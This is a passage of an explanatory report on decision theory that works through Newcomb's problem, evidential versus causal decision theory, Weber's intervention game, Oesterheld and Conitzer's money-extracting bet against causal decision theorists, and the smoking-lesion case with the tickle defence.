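Neal argues that the forecast can depend probabilistically on the choice without depending on it causally. One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore accept the same joint distribution and disagree only about which probabilities to use as weights. Neal cites the philosopher David Lewis for the causal side. Lewis thought it essential to define utility using the unconditional probabilities of hypotheses about what depends on the agent's acts.

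The complaint that the story is underspecified is still partly right. The last column of the table does not show why choice and forecast are correlated. It would look the same if the predictor had watched each person choose, misread 18 per cent of the choices, and filled the boxes afterwards. So even a complete joint distribution over choice and forecast does not determine the causal structure. In Newcomb's story, the predictor acts first and nobody can change the boxes later, which partly settles it.

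A common cause does not by itself show that two-boxing is right. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) use a common cause to argue for one-boxing in *The philosopher's paradox*. According to Neal, they see the final choice as the result of a process that began before the prediction. He replies that people can reconsider a view they hold and reach a quite different conclusion.

The Alignment Forum's page on Newcomb's problem attributes another argument for one-boxing to logical decision theories, which tell an agent to decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision procedure. In this model, whether that procedure outputs one-boxing or two-boxing is a logical fact that affects both the forecast and the choice, so the agent prefers the output to be one-boxing.

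This common factor differs from temperament in the example above. If a bold person takes one box, she was still bold when the predictor examined her. But if the predictor's forecast depends on the output of her reasoning, and she regards herself as choosing that output, she will not treat the forecast as fixed. A two-boxer will object that the chooser can choose only her act, and that the predictor made the forecast before she chose it. Drawing a third node does not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what she is choosing.

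### Who moves last?

A chooser may also be unsure whether the predictor has finished. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) treats this doubt as the missing premise and assigns it a probability.

Weber's game has three steps. The predictor first puts the million in the opaque box or leaves it empty. The chooser then decides without knowing which it has done. Finally, she believes there is a probability p that the predictor can observe her decision and change the contents before she receives them; otherwise the original contents stay. The predictor wants only to be right, so if it gets the chance, it will make sure the box contains the million if she takes one box and is empty if she takes both. It will also empty the box if she randomises, as Nozick stipulated.

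Write m for the million and n for the thousand, as before, and x for the amount that the predictor originally put in the opaque box, which is either m or 0. The expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: (1 − p) × x + p × m
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × x + n

The term with x is the same in both lines, so the original contents do not affect the comparison. One-boxing is at least as good when p is at least n/m. With Newcomb's amounts, the threshold is 0.001, so someone who thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor can still change the box should leave the other $1,000. Randomising is always worse than taking both boxes, because it gives up some of the $1,000 and gains nothing if the predictor intervenes.

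This calculation assumes that the chooser is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the expected amount of money. Weber also assumes that the predictor knows p and that both sides know the rules. The predictor can then work out her choice in advance. If p is below 0.001, it leaves the box empty and she takes both. If p is above 0.001, it puts in the million and she takes one. Its forecast is right in both cases, and it needs no record of past success. Weber therefore derives the predictor's accuracy, which Jeffrey's calculation assumes.

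Weber extends the game to choosers who are not risk-neutral, and finds that there are generally two thresholds. If the chooser expects the opaque box to be empty at the start, she should take one box when p is at least

[u(n) − u(0)] / [u(m) − u(0)].

If she expects it to be full, the threshold is

[u(m + n) − u(m)] / [u(m + n) − u(n)].

Suppose, for illustration, that her utility is the square root of the money, which makes her averse to risk. The threshold is then about 0.032 if she expects an empty box and about 0.0005 if she expects a full one. If she expects an empty box, taking only that box is a gamble that the predictor will intervene. If she expects a full one, taking only that box brings the million for certain, and the extra $1,000 from taking both adds too little to her utility to justify more than a tiny risk that the predictor will empty the box. For values of p between these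 thresholds, Weber finds an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, in which the predictor fills the box and she takes only that box. He calls it the unique equilibrium, but there seems to be another, in which the predictor leaves the box empty and she, expecting this, does best by taking both. The predictor is right in this case too. She cannot see the predictor's first move, so she has no way to tell from the game which equilibrium she is in.

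For a risk-seeking chooser the thresholds come in the opposite order. For example, if her utility is the square of the money, the thresholds are 0.000001 with an empty box and about 0.002 with a full one. For values of p between them, she takes one box if she expects it to be empty and both if she expects the million to be there. So the predictor risks being wrong whatever it does at the start. Weber notes that the predictor could avoid this risk by threatening never to put in the million, even if it later saw her take one box. But the threat would not be credible, because carrying it out would make the predictor's forecast wrong.

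Weber suggests that his game could also explain the predictor's record. If people's values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 99.9 per cent of them would be above the threshold at which a risk-neutral chooser takes one box. A predictor that always predicted one-boxing would then be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But this is the undiscriminating predictor behind Levi's objection, and it would succeed because one-boxing is popular.

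Weber's threshold also follows from treating Fearful's and Realist's games as two hypotheses. Suppose the chooser gives probability p to a predictor that matches her choice perfectly, and 1 − p to one that forecasts one-boxing with a fixed probability q whatever she does. The accuracy she should expect is p + (1 − p) × q if she takes one box, and p + (1 − p) × (1 − q) if she takes two. These add up to 1 + p. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when the sum is above 1.001, that is, when p is above 0.001. A chooser who is unsure which game she is playing can therefore still calculate what to do, even though nobody can play both at once.

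Wolpert and Benford consider something similar in a footnote to the first version of their paper, where the chooser may pick which of the two games to play. Fearful's game with a perfect predictor guarantees her $1,000,000 if she takes one box. Realist's game is better only if the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability above 0.999. (The footnote recommends two-boxing in Fearful's game when this condition fails, but that must be a slip, since two-boxing pays only $1,000 there.)

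Weber's chooser has a causal reason to take one box, because her decision may change what is in it. A follower of CDT who also doubted that the contents were fixed would do the same calculation and take one box. In the standard story there is no such doubt. Neal, for example, stipulates that the contents cannot change after the predictor has filled the boxes, and that the participants ignore any chance that they are mistaken about the set-up. This makes p zero, so Weber's chooser takes both boxes. Weber's result matters more for someone who cannot quite believe the story. If she is less than 99.9 per cent sure that the predictor can no longer change what is in the box, she should take only the opaque box, even if she is a committed two-boxer.

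## How can the same probabilities favour taking both boxes?

A two-boxer who believes that the contents are fixed can accept every number in the joint distribution. Take the even table again, with r = 0.9 and half of all choosers taking one box. Adding the two cells in which the predictor forecast one box gives P(F1) = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Since the choice cannot change what is in the box, the two-boxer argues, the chance of the million is 0.5 whichever act she is considering, and that number belongs in both sums:

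- One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing is now $1,000 better, whereas one-boxing was $799,000 better with the conditional probabilities. The expected payoffs depend on how many people take one box. If 99 in 100 do, P(F1) rises to 0.892, and the expected payoffs become $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. But the difference is always $1,000, because both calculations use the same probability of getting the million.

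The axioms of probability allow both calculations. They require the cells to be non-negative and to sum to 1, and together with the definition of conditional probability they link the two kinds of weight: 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1. Someone can therefore consistently believe that P(F1) = 0.5 and that P(F1|C1) = 0.9. But the axioms do not refer to acts or specify which of these numbers to multiply by a payoff. That requires a rule of choice, such as EDT or CDT.

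An evidentialist (a follower of EDT) can appeal instead to an axiom about utility, Jeffrey's formula, which fixes the desirability of every proposition, including acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that an act's evidential expected utility then equals its desirability, so a causalist (a follower of CDT) has to hold that rational people sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts. Causalists accept this because, in their view, Jeffrey's desirability measures how good the news of an act would be, and the aim of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news.

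The textbook gives a case in which the two aims diverge sharply. Before the chooser decides, the predictor threatens to show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes even as an evidentialist, because her choice will no longer be evidence about them. Refusing to pay is therefore evidence that the predictor forecast two boxes, and at r = 0.9 it has an expected payoff of about $101,000. Paying and then taking one box has an expected payoff of $800,000, so EDT recommends paying to avoid seeing the contents.

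### What would happen if she took one box?

Using P(F1) for both acts works only because the chooser cannot influence the forecast. The student was wrong to use her overall chance of passing for both acts, because studying would have helped her. A causal theory needs a formula that gives 0.5 for both acts in the box problem, but 0.9 for studying and 0.2 for not studying in the exam problem.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, supplied one that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had also proposed. For each act, Gibbard and Harper hold, a person should ask what would happen if she performed it. Write A □→ O for "if I were to do A, O would happen". The expected utility of A is then

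U(A) = P(A □→ O1) × u(O1) + P(A □→ O2) × u(O2) + …

where O1, O2 and so on are the possible outcomes.

The probability of such a conditional can differ from a conditional probability because people can suppose something in two ways. The textbook's example is the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already know, including that Hitler did not use such weapons, we infer that something must have stopped him. If we instead ask what would have happened had Germany built them, the likely answer is that he would have used them. Conditional probabilities correspond to the first kind of supposition, while causal decision theorists use the second.

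For the boxes, they also assume that a free choice makes no difference to anything earlier. In this report's notation, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) writes this assumption as P(C1 □→ F1) = P(F1). The same holds for C2, so the weight is 0.5 for both acts.

This conditional can also be read in other ways. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who always insists on eight hours' sleep. It seems true that if he had got up two hours earlier, he would have gone to bed two hours earlier, though getting up cannot affect the night before. A one-boxer could likewise say that if she took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditional excludes such "backtracking", and the paper allows them to. But the stipulation then includes the causal premise, and an evidentialist can ask why a chooser should care about conditionals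 restricted in this way.

The formula can also misvalue an option. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 for heads. If you decline, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, so neither "If I took the bet, I would lose $99" nor "If I took the bet, I would lose $100" is true. If you give both conditionals probability zero, the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as declining it. Gallow uses this example in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* to explain why David Lewis wanted something more general.

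In his article *Causal Decision Theory*, published in 1981, Lewis divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. With K1, K2 and so on for the hypotheses, his formula is

U(A) = P(K1) × u(A, K1) + P(K2) × u(A, K2) + …

The probabilities of the hypotheses are unconditional, but the hypotheses can include chances. In the coin example, you can be sure of a single hypothesis, that taking the bet gives an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so the bet is worth −$99.50. The student can likewise be sure that she would have a 0.9 chance of passing if she studied and a 0.2 chance if she didn't, which restores the correct values of 0.1 and −0.6. For Newcomb's problem, Schwarz's *IDT again* lists two hypotheses, that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Each has probability 0.5 in the even table.

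Other causalists, Sobel and Joyce, reach the same figures using an operation called imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility to whatever would have been the case if the agent had done A. Conditioning instead removes the possibilities in which she does not do A and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

| | Original table | Conditioned on C1 | Imaged on C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and F1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
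| C1 and F2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C2 and F1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 and F2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Under imaging, the 0.05 in the third row moves to the first, because a two-boxer who faces a full box would still have faced a full box if she had taken only one. The 0.45 in the fourth row moves to the second for the same reason. The columns for C1 use the same story and the same four numbers, but differ in what happens to the probability of the act she does not choose.

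Gallow proves that these formulas agree if every act has a definite outcome in every possible situation, the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, and each outcome is a combination of an act and a state. The standard Newcomb problem meets these conditions. The differences between the causal theories therefore matter for chancy or indeterminate cases, but do not help settle whether to take one box or two.

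### Is a choice an intervention?

A causal model also gives the weight 0.5. In the earlier example, the predictor forecasts one box for nine in ten cautious people and one in ten bold ones. A one-boxer there has a 0.82 chance of the million, because taking one box is a sign of caution. But if something outside the model makes her take one box, her act is no longer a sign of her temperament. She is then as likely to be bold as cautious, so her chance of the million is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Setting a variable from outside in this way, which cuts the arrows that lead into it, is called an intervention.

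Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and that the two sides differ only over whether a choice is an intervention. On this view, they agree about what rationality requires. As Schwarz explains the proposal, the correlation between one-boxing and the million disappears once the chooser conditions on an intervention to take one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) similarly represents EDT, CDT and functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories, as three operations on one graph of Newcomb's problem.

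The philosopher Reuben Stern accepts this framework but thinks that neither theory always gives the rational answer. His *Decision and Intervention* argues that agents should sometimes regard their decisions as interventions, sometimes regard themselves as unable to intervene, and sometimes be unsure. One can fill in the details of Newcomb's problem so that the chooser should think she cannot intervene. The right answer therefore depends on how the graph represents her agency, in particular on whether an arrow runs into her choice from whatever the predictor examined.

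*Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, shows an attraction of his view. The view traces the dispute to a fairly ordinary idea of what genuine choice requires, and nobody has to say that people should sometimes avoid the option they expect to leave them best off. Intervening is, very roughly, making yourself act by means that none of the other factors in the model caused.

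Few choosers in Newcomb's story could believe that their own choice is an intervention. The people in the predictor's record also deliberated and felt free, and the predictor was right about 90 per cent of them. If their choices had been interventions, the record would show no correlation between choice and forecast. So a chooser who thinks she is intervening has to regard herself as an exception to the record.

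A chooser who is unsure whether she is intervening would need to be very confident that she is before taking both boxes. Suppose she gives intervening the same probability, s, whichever act she chooses, and otherwise expects the predictor's usual accuracy of 0.9. The probability of the million is then higher by (1 − s) × 0.8 if she takes one box than if she takes two. By Jeffrey's formula, she should take one box whenever this difference exceeds 0.001, so she should do so unless she is at least 99.875 per cent sure that she is intervening.

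A causalist may prefer not to rest her case on such a claim. Lewis's formula gives 0.5 even if her temperament causes her choice, because all that matters in the formula is what the contents depend on. Stern (2017) proposed a version of Lewis's theory in terms of causal models in *Interventionist decision theory*. Schwarz once thought this version would let interventionists treat acts as ordinary events, but Stern convinced him in conversation that it was not so easy.

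### Which theory would a policy-maker teach?

All these formulas use the chooser's own probabilities, whether or not they match the facts. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on the subject rarely separate these probabilities from the facts, and that they call one theory better than another without defining "better". He tries to draw that distinction and define "better" with structural equations, a standard tool of causal statistics.

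Each variable in his models is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. An agent is one set of values for all the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. To find what would happen if an agent acted differently, one replaces the equation for her act with the new act and recalculates everything that depends on it.

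This gives two objective averages for each act: the average utility of the people who actually do it, and the average utility that would result if everyone did it. Sjölander then adds a variable for each agent's subjective model of the population. A follower of EDT picks the act with the highest first average according to her model, and a follower of CDT picks the act with the highest second average according to hers. The added variable makes it possible to distinguish people who follow a bad theory from people who follow a good theory but have false beliefs.

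Both averages describe a whole population, and Sjölander sees no reason why an agent should maximise anything but her own utility. Under his "personal decision theory", she chooses the act that would bring her the most utility, according to her model of her own case. In his example, 60 out of 100 people would be better off smoking and the other 40 would be worse off. If they all follow CDT with correct models, they all smoke and 60 are better off for it. Under personal decision theory, only those 60 smoke, so all 100 people get the better result.

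Bamberger had asked for much the same thing in his letter about the boxes, namely what each choice would pay one given person. Sjölander suspects that some causalists meant this all along, though he found no clear statement of it. His suspicion seems fair, because the formulas of Gibbard and Harper and of Lewis already use the agent's beliefs about what her act would bring about.

Sjölander compares the theories from the position of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one of them, for example through education. He measures each theory by the average utility that would result. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory, under two assumptions. The agents' models must be correct in the respects that their theory uses, and the theory must affect utility only through the acts it leads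 to.

The first assumption asks a great deal of personal decision theory, because each agent must know exactly what every act would bring her. In Newcomb's problem she would have to know what is in the opaque box. (This makes no difference to her act, since she takes both boxes either way.)

Newcomb's problem can also break the second assumption. The predictor may go by age, sex and education, but it may also notice eye movements or neural activity that the chooser's decision theory affects. Her theory then influences the forecast directly, although her act does not. In Sjölander's model, followers of CDT and of personal decision theory take both boxes. Followers of EDT take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. With m for the million and n for the thousand, the average payoffs are:

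- If everyone follows CDT: n + m × (the chance of a one-box forecast under CDT)
- If everyone follows EDT: m × (the chance of a one-box forecast under EDT)

Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast. CDT does better exactly when Δ is less than n/m, which is 0.001 with Newcomb's amounts. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT is ahead by $1,000. EDT is ahead by $99,000 if Δ is 0.1, and by $999,000 if the decision theory completely determines the forecast.

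Personal decision theory ties with CDT here because Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they always recommend the same act. He adds that a theory that told people to randomise might beat all three, but Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone expected to randomise would prevent that.

When Δ is zero, EDT loses because of an assumption that an evidentialist could reject. Sjölander assumes that the evidentialist has a correct model of the population before the policy-maker intervened, when one-boxers found the million more often than two-boxers. After the intervention, everyone takes one box, but the predictor still forecasts from age, sex and education. The old statistics no longer describe her population, and an evidentialist who knew about the intervention would not use them.

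The causalist can also accept the opposite result. When Δ is large, the policy-maker causes opaque boxes to be filled by changing what the predictor will observe, so the benefit is causal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a follower of CDT who could act before the predictor examined her would commit herself to taking one box, and would even pay to do so. She takes both only if she must choose after the forecast. Sjölander's measure therefore identifies which theory it would be profitable to teach beforehand, but gives someone already in front of the boxes no new reason to take only one.

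### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers often press a simpler test of performance, which is to look at who has the money. Imagine 1,000 choosers in the proportions of the even table:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 450 get $1,000,000 | 50 get $0 | $900,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 50 get $1,001,000 | 450 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

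One-boxers base their argument on the last column, which two-boxers do not dispute. Two-boxers point to the other columns, where people who took both boxes got $1,000 more than people who took only one when the boxes held the same amounts.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million to be had by the time they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already argued similarly that a good enough predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich, but that this is no reason to become irrational at the last moment.

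Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept this moral, and concluded with regret that they need not. Both sides would have to accept it if a predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be. So he imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. This story contradicts itself whichever choice that is. If it is one-boxing, the announcement makes the million very likely for someone who takes one box and very unlikely for someone who takes two, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. The same problem arises if it is two-boxing. Nor can the two choices be equally good according to EDT, because the predictor would then never leave the million, and the extra $1,000 would break the tie.

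So when an evidentialist chooses, she can never expect the predictor to have enriched people who choose irrationally by her standards. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, called the dispute a standoff because evidentialists can consistently take the two-boxers' poverty as evidence against them, while two-boxers can consistently deny that it proves anything.

### A bet that CDT accepts at a loss

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem ends up with less than a one-boxer, but she does not lose money. She leaves with at least $1,000, and since she expects the opaque box to be empty, she would never pay more than $1,000 to play. The standoff depends on this feature, which Oesterheld and Conitzer set out to remove. The argument from riches would be harder to dismiss if CDT led someone to hand over money she could have kept.

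In their example, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. The buyer and seller both believe the prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about the expected amount of money, and he has no coin or other device to make his choice unpredictable.

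Whichever box he buys contains $3 only if the prediction was wrong. His expected payoff, conditional on buying, is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Declining costs nothing, so under EDT he should decline.

The causal calculation uses the buyer's unconditional probability that each box is full. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the seller predicted B1 or B2, and p0 the probability that she predicted no purchase. These sum to 1. B1 is full unless she predicted B1, so it is full with probability p0 + p2, and B2 is full with probability p0 + p1. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a buyer who follows CDT will buy a box whatever he believes about the prediction.

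Both calculations can come from one joint distribution. Suppose the buyer is sure that he will buy, thinks himself equally likely to choose either box, and is sure that the seller foresaw a purchase:

| | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys B1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Buys B2 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

B1 contains the money if the seller predicted B2. The right-hand column gives a total probability of 0.5 for this, so buying B1 seems to offer a gain of $0.50. Among the cases in which the buyer chooses B1, however, the probability is only 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. He knows beforehand that as soon as he has paid his dollar, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

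The loss here is only expected, and the two sides disagree about what counts as an expectation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, and on Monday he sees that purchase as an outsider would, as an average loss of $0.25. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

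### What can a causalist reply?

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a follower of CDT well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05 from one of them, and still loses about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people on the internet and had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over some 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read, she can predict its choice perfectly.

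Tossing a coin to choose a box would protect the buyer, but under CDT he is at best indifferent between doing that and taking the box that looks better. The seller can also discourage this by emptying both boxes if she sees him use a coin. Randomising then causes a loss, so a causalist will buy a box without randomising.

Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases. This reply is awkward for a two-boxer, because the case closely resembles the problem that made CDT famous.

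Causalists can also respond to the Monday offer by arguing that a person's view of a decision may reasonably change over time. For example, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to one box before the forecast, but would take both afterwards. Similarly, if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before she looks inside, but would take both once she has looked. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these examples but argue that an event explains the change in each, either the predictor finishing its examination or the chooser seeing the money. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his mind only because CDT treats the present choice differently from future ones. Even if the causalist reply succeeded, it would not apply to the original offer, which involves a single decision.

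A causalist can apply Lewis's defence to that offer. At least one box always contains $3, so the buyer could always have made $2 by choosing the right box. Given what was in the boxes, his mistake was to pick the wrong one, and declining would also have been a mistake. This is consistent, but it doesn't help him choose a box, because settling on either one is evidence that the money is in the other. A buyer who takes the offer 1,000 times can expect to end up about $250 poorer than one who always declines. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer could at least say that nobody had offered her the million, but here the buyer can get the better result by declining and keeping his dollar.

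Some causalists would rather amend CDT. One amendment allows only ratifiable acts, those that still look best by CDT's standard once the agent is sure that she will perform them. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he is sure of buying B1, B2 looks better, and if he is sure of buying B2, B1 looks better. If he is sure of declining, he expects both boxes to contain money, so buying either looks better. Under another amendment, the agent follows whatever plan she would have committed to at the start. Refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20, so the buyer turns down Monday's offer and avoids the certain loss. But the seller has already made her prediction, so the plan that CDT favours on Monday is still to buy a box, and he loses money on average as before. This amendment also makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on trivial facts about the past. If the agent faced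 any decision before the predictor examined her, even whether to eat a peppermint, she should take one box. Otherwise, she should take both.

The most promising amendment that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. He instead considers several distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judges each act by its lowest expected value across them. Buying either box then has a negative value, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem the same rule favours two-boxing, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. A causalist therefore doesn't have to become a one-boxer because of the betting case, though Oesterheld and Conitzer call it a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its orthodox form. However, a buyer who follows the amended rule must turn down both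 boxes even though he is certain that at least one holds three times its price.

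## What changes when the reasoner's knowledge of themselves is included?

The joint distributions so far described choosers in general, and each chooser treated herself as a typical member of the group. But deliberators usually know more about themselves. For example, they may feel drawn to one option and know why. A follower of EDT should condition on all this before she conditions on her act. Some evidentialists argue that when EDT seems to give absurd advice, the description of the case omits something the agent would know.

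The standard example is the smoking lesion. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take this hypothesis seriously. The hypothesis was wrong, but it makes a clear decision problem.

Suppose that 20 per cent of people have an inherited lesion. Of these carriers, 80 per cent smoke, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Half of the carriers get cancer, as do 5 per cent of the others, and smoking makes no difference to either figure. Among 1,000 people the numbers are:

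| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| No lesion | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Everyone | 320 | 88 | 680 | 52 |

In the bottom row, 27.5 per cent of smokers have cancer, but only about 7.65 per cent of non-smokers. Let smoking be worth +10 and cancer −100. The conditional expected utilities are then:

- Smoking: 10 − 0.275 × 100 = −17.5
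- Abstaining: −0.0765 × 100 = −7.65

EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. CDT uses the overall cancer rate of 14 per cent for both acts, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −14. Someone who followed EDT with these figures would quit whether smoking caused cancer or merely indicated it, though the tobacco companies assumed that people who believed the latter would keep smoking.

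### Feeling the urge

Now add the proposition "I feel the urge to smoke", and assume that the lesion affects smoking only by producing this urge. Suppose that 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of other people feel it. Whether or not they have the lesion, seven in eight people with the urge smoke, and one in eight people without the urge smoke. These figures give the same smoking rates as before, 80 per cent for carriers and 20 per cent for the rest.

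A person who knows whether she feels the urge can use the cancer rate among people like her:

| | Chance of cancer | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the urge | 36.2% | −26.2 | −36.2 |
| Does not feel it | 6.2% | 3.8 | −6.2 |

The urge is bad news, because 69 per cent of the people who feel it have the lesion. But the urge screens off the act from the lesion, so once she has taken the urge into account, her chance of cancer is the same whether she smokes or abstains. Smoking is better by 10 in both rows, and would also be better with any other figures that satisfied the same assumption.

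This is the "tickle defence" of EDT, named after the noticeable feeling it relies on. Its best-known version comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) summarises Eells as holding that an agent's act results from her beliefs and desires, and that she can feel their pull before she acts. The state that does the screening off therefore need not be a craving. For example, if the lesion works by making people enjoy smoking more, a smoker who enters +10 in her calculation has already used the relevant evidence about herself.

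In a causal model, the lesion is a confounder, meaning it influences both the act and the outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the tickle defence as one way of holding confounders fixed. The urge lies on the path from the lesion to smoking, so the agent can remove the misleading correlation by conditioning on the urge, just as they could by conditioning on the lesion, but without needing a genetic test.

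### An influence she cannot feel

The defence works only if the lesion influences the agent's act entirely through a state she can detect. A critic can change the story so that there is no such state. For example, the lesion might also weaken people's resolve at the last moment without anyone noticing.

Suppose that among people with the urge, 90 per cent of carriers smoke but only 80 per cent of non-carriers do. Smoking is then still some evidence of the lesion, but its conditional expected utility is about 1.6 higher than that of abstaining. If only 70 per cent of non-carriers smoke, abstaining has the higher conditional expected utility, by about 4.2. The tickle defence therefore succeeds as long as the remaining difference in the chance of cancer is less than 0.1, the ratio of the two utilities, even if some correlation remains.

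But the critic will say that none of this should matter. Smoking is harmless in both versions, so it seems odd that a rational person should give it up when an influence she doesn't feel is a little stronger. On this view, even when EDT recommends smoking, it does so only because of a convenient fact about her psychology.

An evidentialist can reply that a lesion that works this way leaves the person with less of a decision to make. Jeffrey takes this view of Fisher's hypothesis. He supposes that the harmful version of the gene gives a smoker nine-to-one odds of continuing, and the harmless version even odds. He thinks such a smoker is trying to discover how her mind is already made up. She can still prefer one outcome to the other, but quitting and continuing are not really her options.

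This reply protects EDT by restricting what counts as a decision. The restriction is a considerable drawback, because much of what people do has causes they cannot feel, and they still want advice about it.

### Which probabilities stay fixed?

Jeffrey also proposed a test for whether an agent regards an act as promoting an outcome or merely as a sign of it. A single joint distribution cannot show this because correlation is symmetric. If cancer is more probable given smoking, then smoking is more probable given cancer. Jeffrey therefore considers how the agent expects her probabilities to change as she deliberates. She treats the act as a cause if the probabilities of the outcome given the act and given its absence stay fixed while the probability of the act changes, a condition he calls rigidity.

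The student deciding whether to study meets the condition. As she becomes more inclined to study, her overall chance of passing rises, but her chance given each choice stays the same, at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not.

The smoker does not meet it. In Jeffrey's account, her probability of smoking changes because she changes her mind about whether she has the lesion. With the original figures and no information about the urge, the conditional probabilities then change as well:

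| Probability of the lesion | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she abstains | Advantage of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 5.1% | 8.4 |
| 0.20 | 27.5% | 7.6% | −9.9 |
| 0.90 | 48.8% | 36.2% | −2.6 |
| 0.99 | 49.9% | 48.3% | 8.4 |

In every row, the chance of cancer is 50 per cent with the lesion and 5 per cent without it, so the lesion passes the test but smoking does not. As she approaches certainty that she has the lesion, or that she doesn't, the advantage of smoking approaches 10.

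In Jeffrey's example, quitting is initially 1.8 better than continuing to smoke. Continuing would be 4.2 better if the smoker learned she had the harmful version of the gene, and 4.96 better if she learned she had the harmless version. Jeffrey concludes that she should prefer to continue even if she never finds out which she has.

An evidentialist might resist that last step, which resembles the two-boxer's appeal to a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Jeffrey gives the smoker's preferences under certainty priority over those she has while uncertain because he holds that a conditional expected utility is a good measure of an act only if it stays constant during deliberation. On this view, his formula still applies to ordinary decisions like the student's, but not to every act at every moment.

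### Whose statistics?

The smoker gets −17.5 only if she treats herself as a random member of the group of 320 smokers. She may have good reason not to, because perhaps they smoked out of habit, whereas she is deciding by calculating expected utility. If everyone who does this calculation with the same figures reaches the same answer, carriers and non-carriers among them act alike, so within that group whether someone smokes is no evidence about whether they have the lesion.

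This point concerns both selection bias and reference classes, the groups whose statistics someone applies to herself. The people in a survey chose to smoke by some process, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion may depend on that process, so it may not apply to someone who decides in a different way.

However, this argument can be applied too widely. Suppose that everyone known to have gone over a certain cliff was drunk. A sober person thinking of jumping could not ignore their deaths just because none of them had calculated an expected utility. She can discount the smoking statistics because the lesion's link with smoking depends on how people come to smoke, but the fall would kill her however she came to jump.

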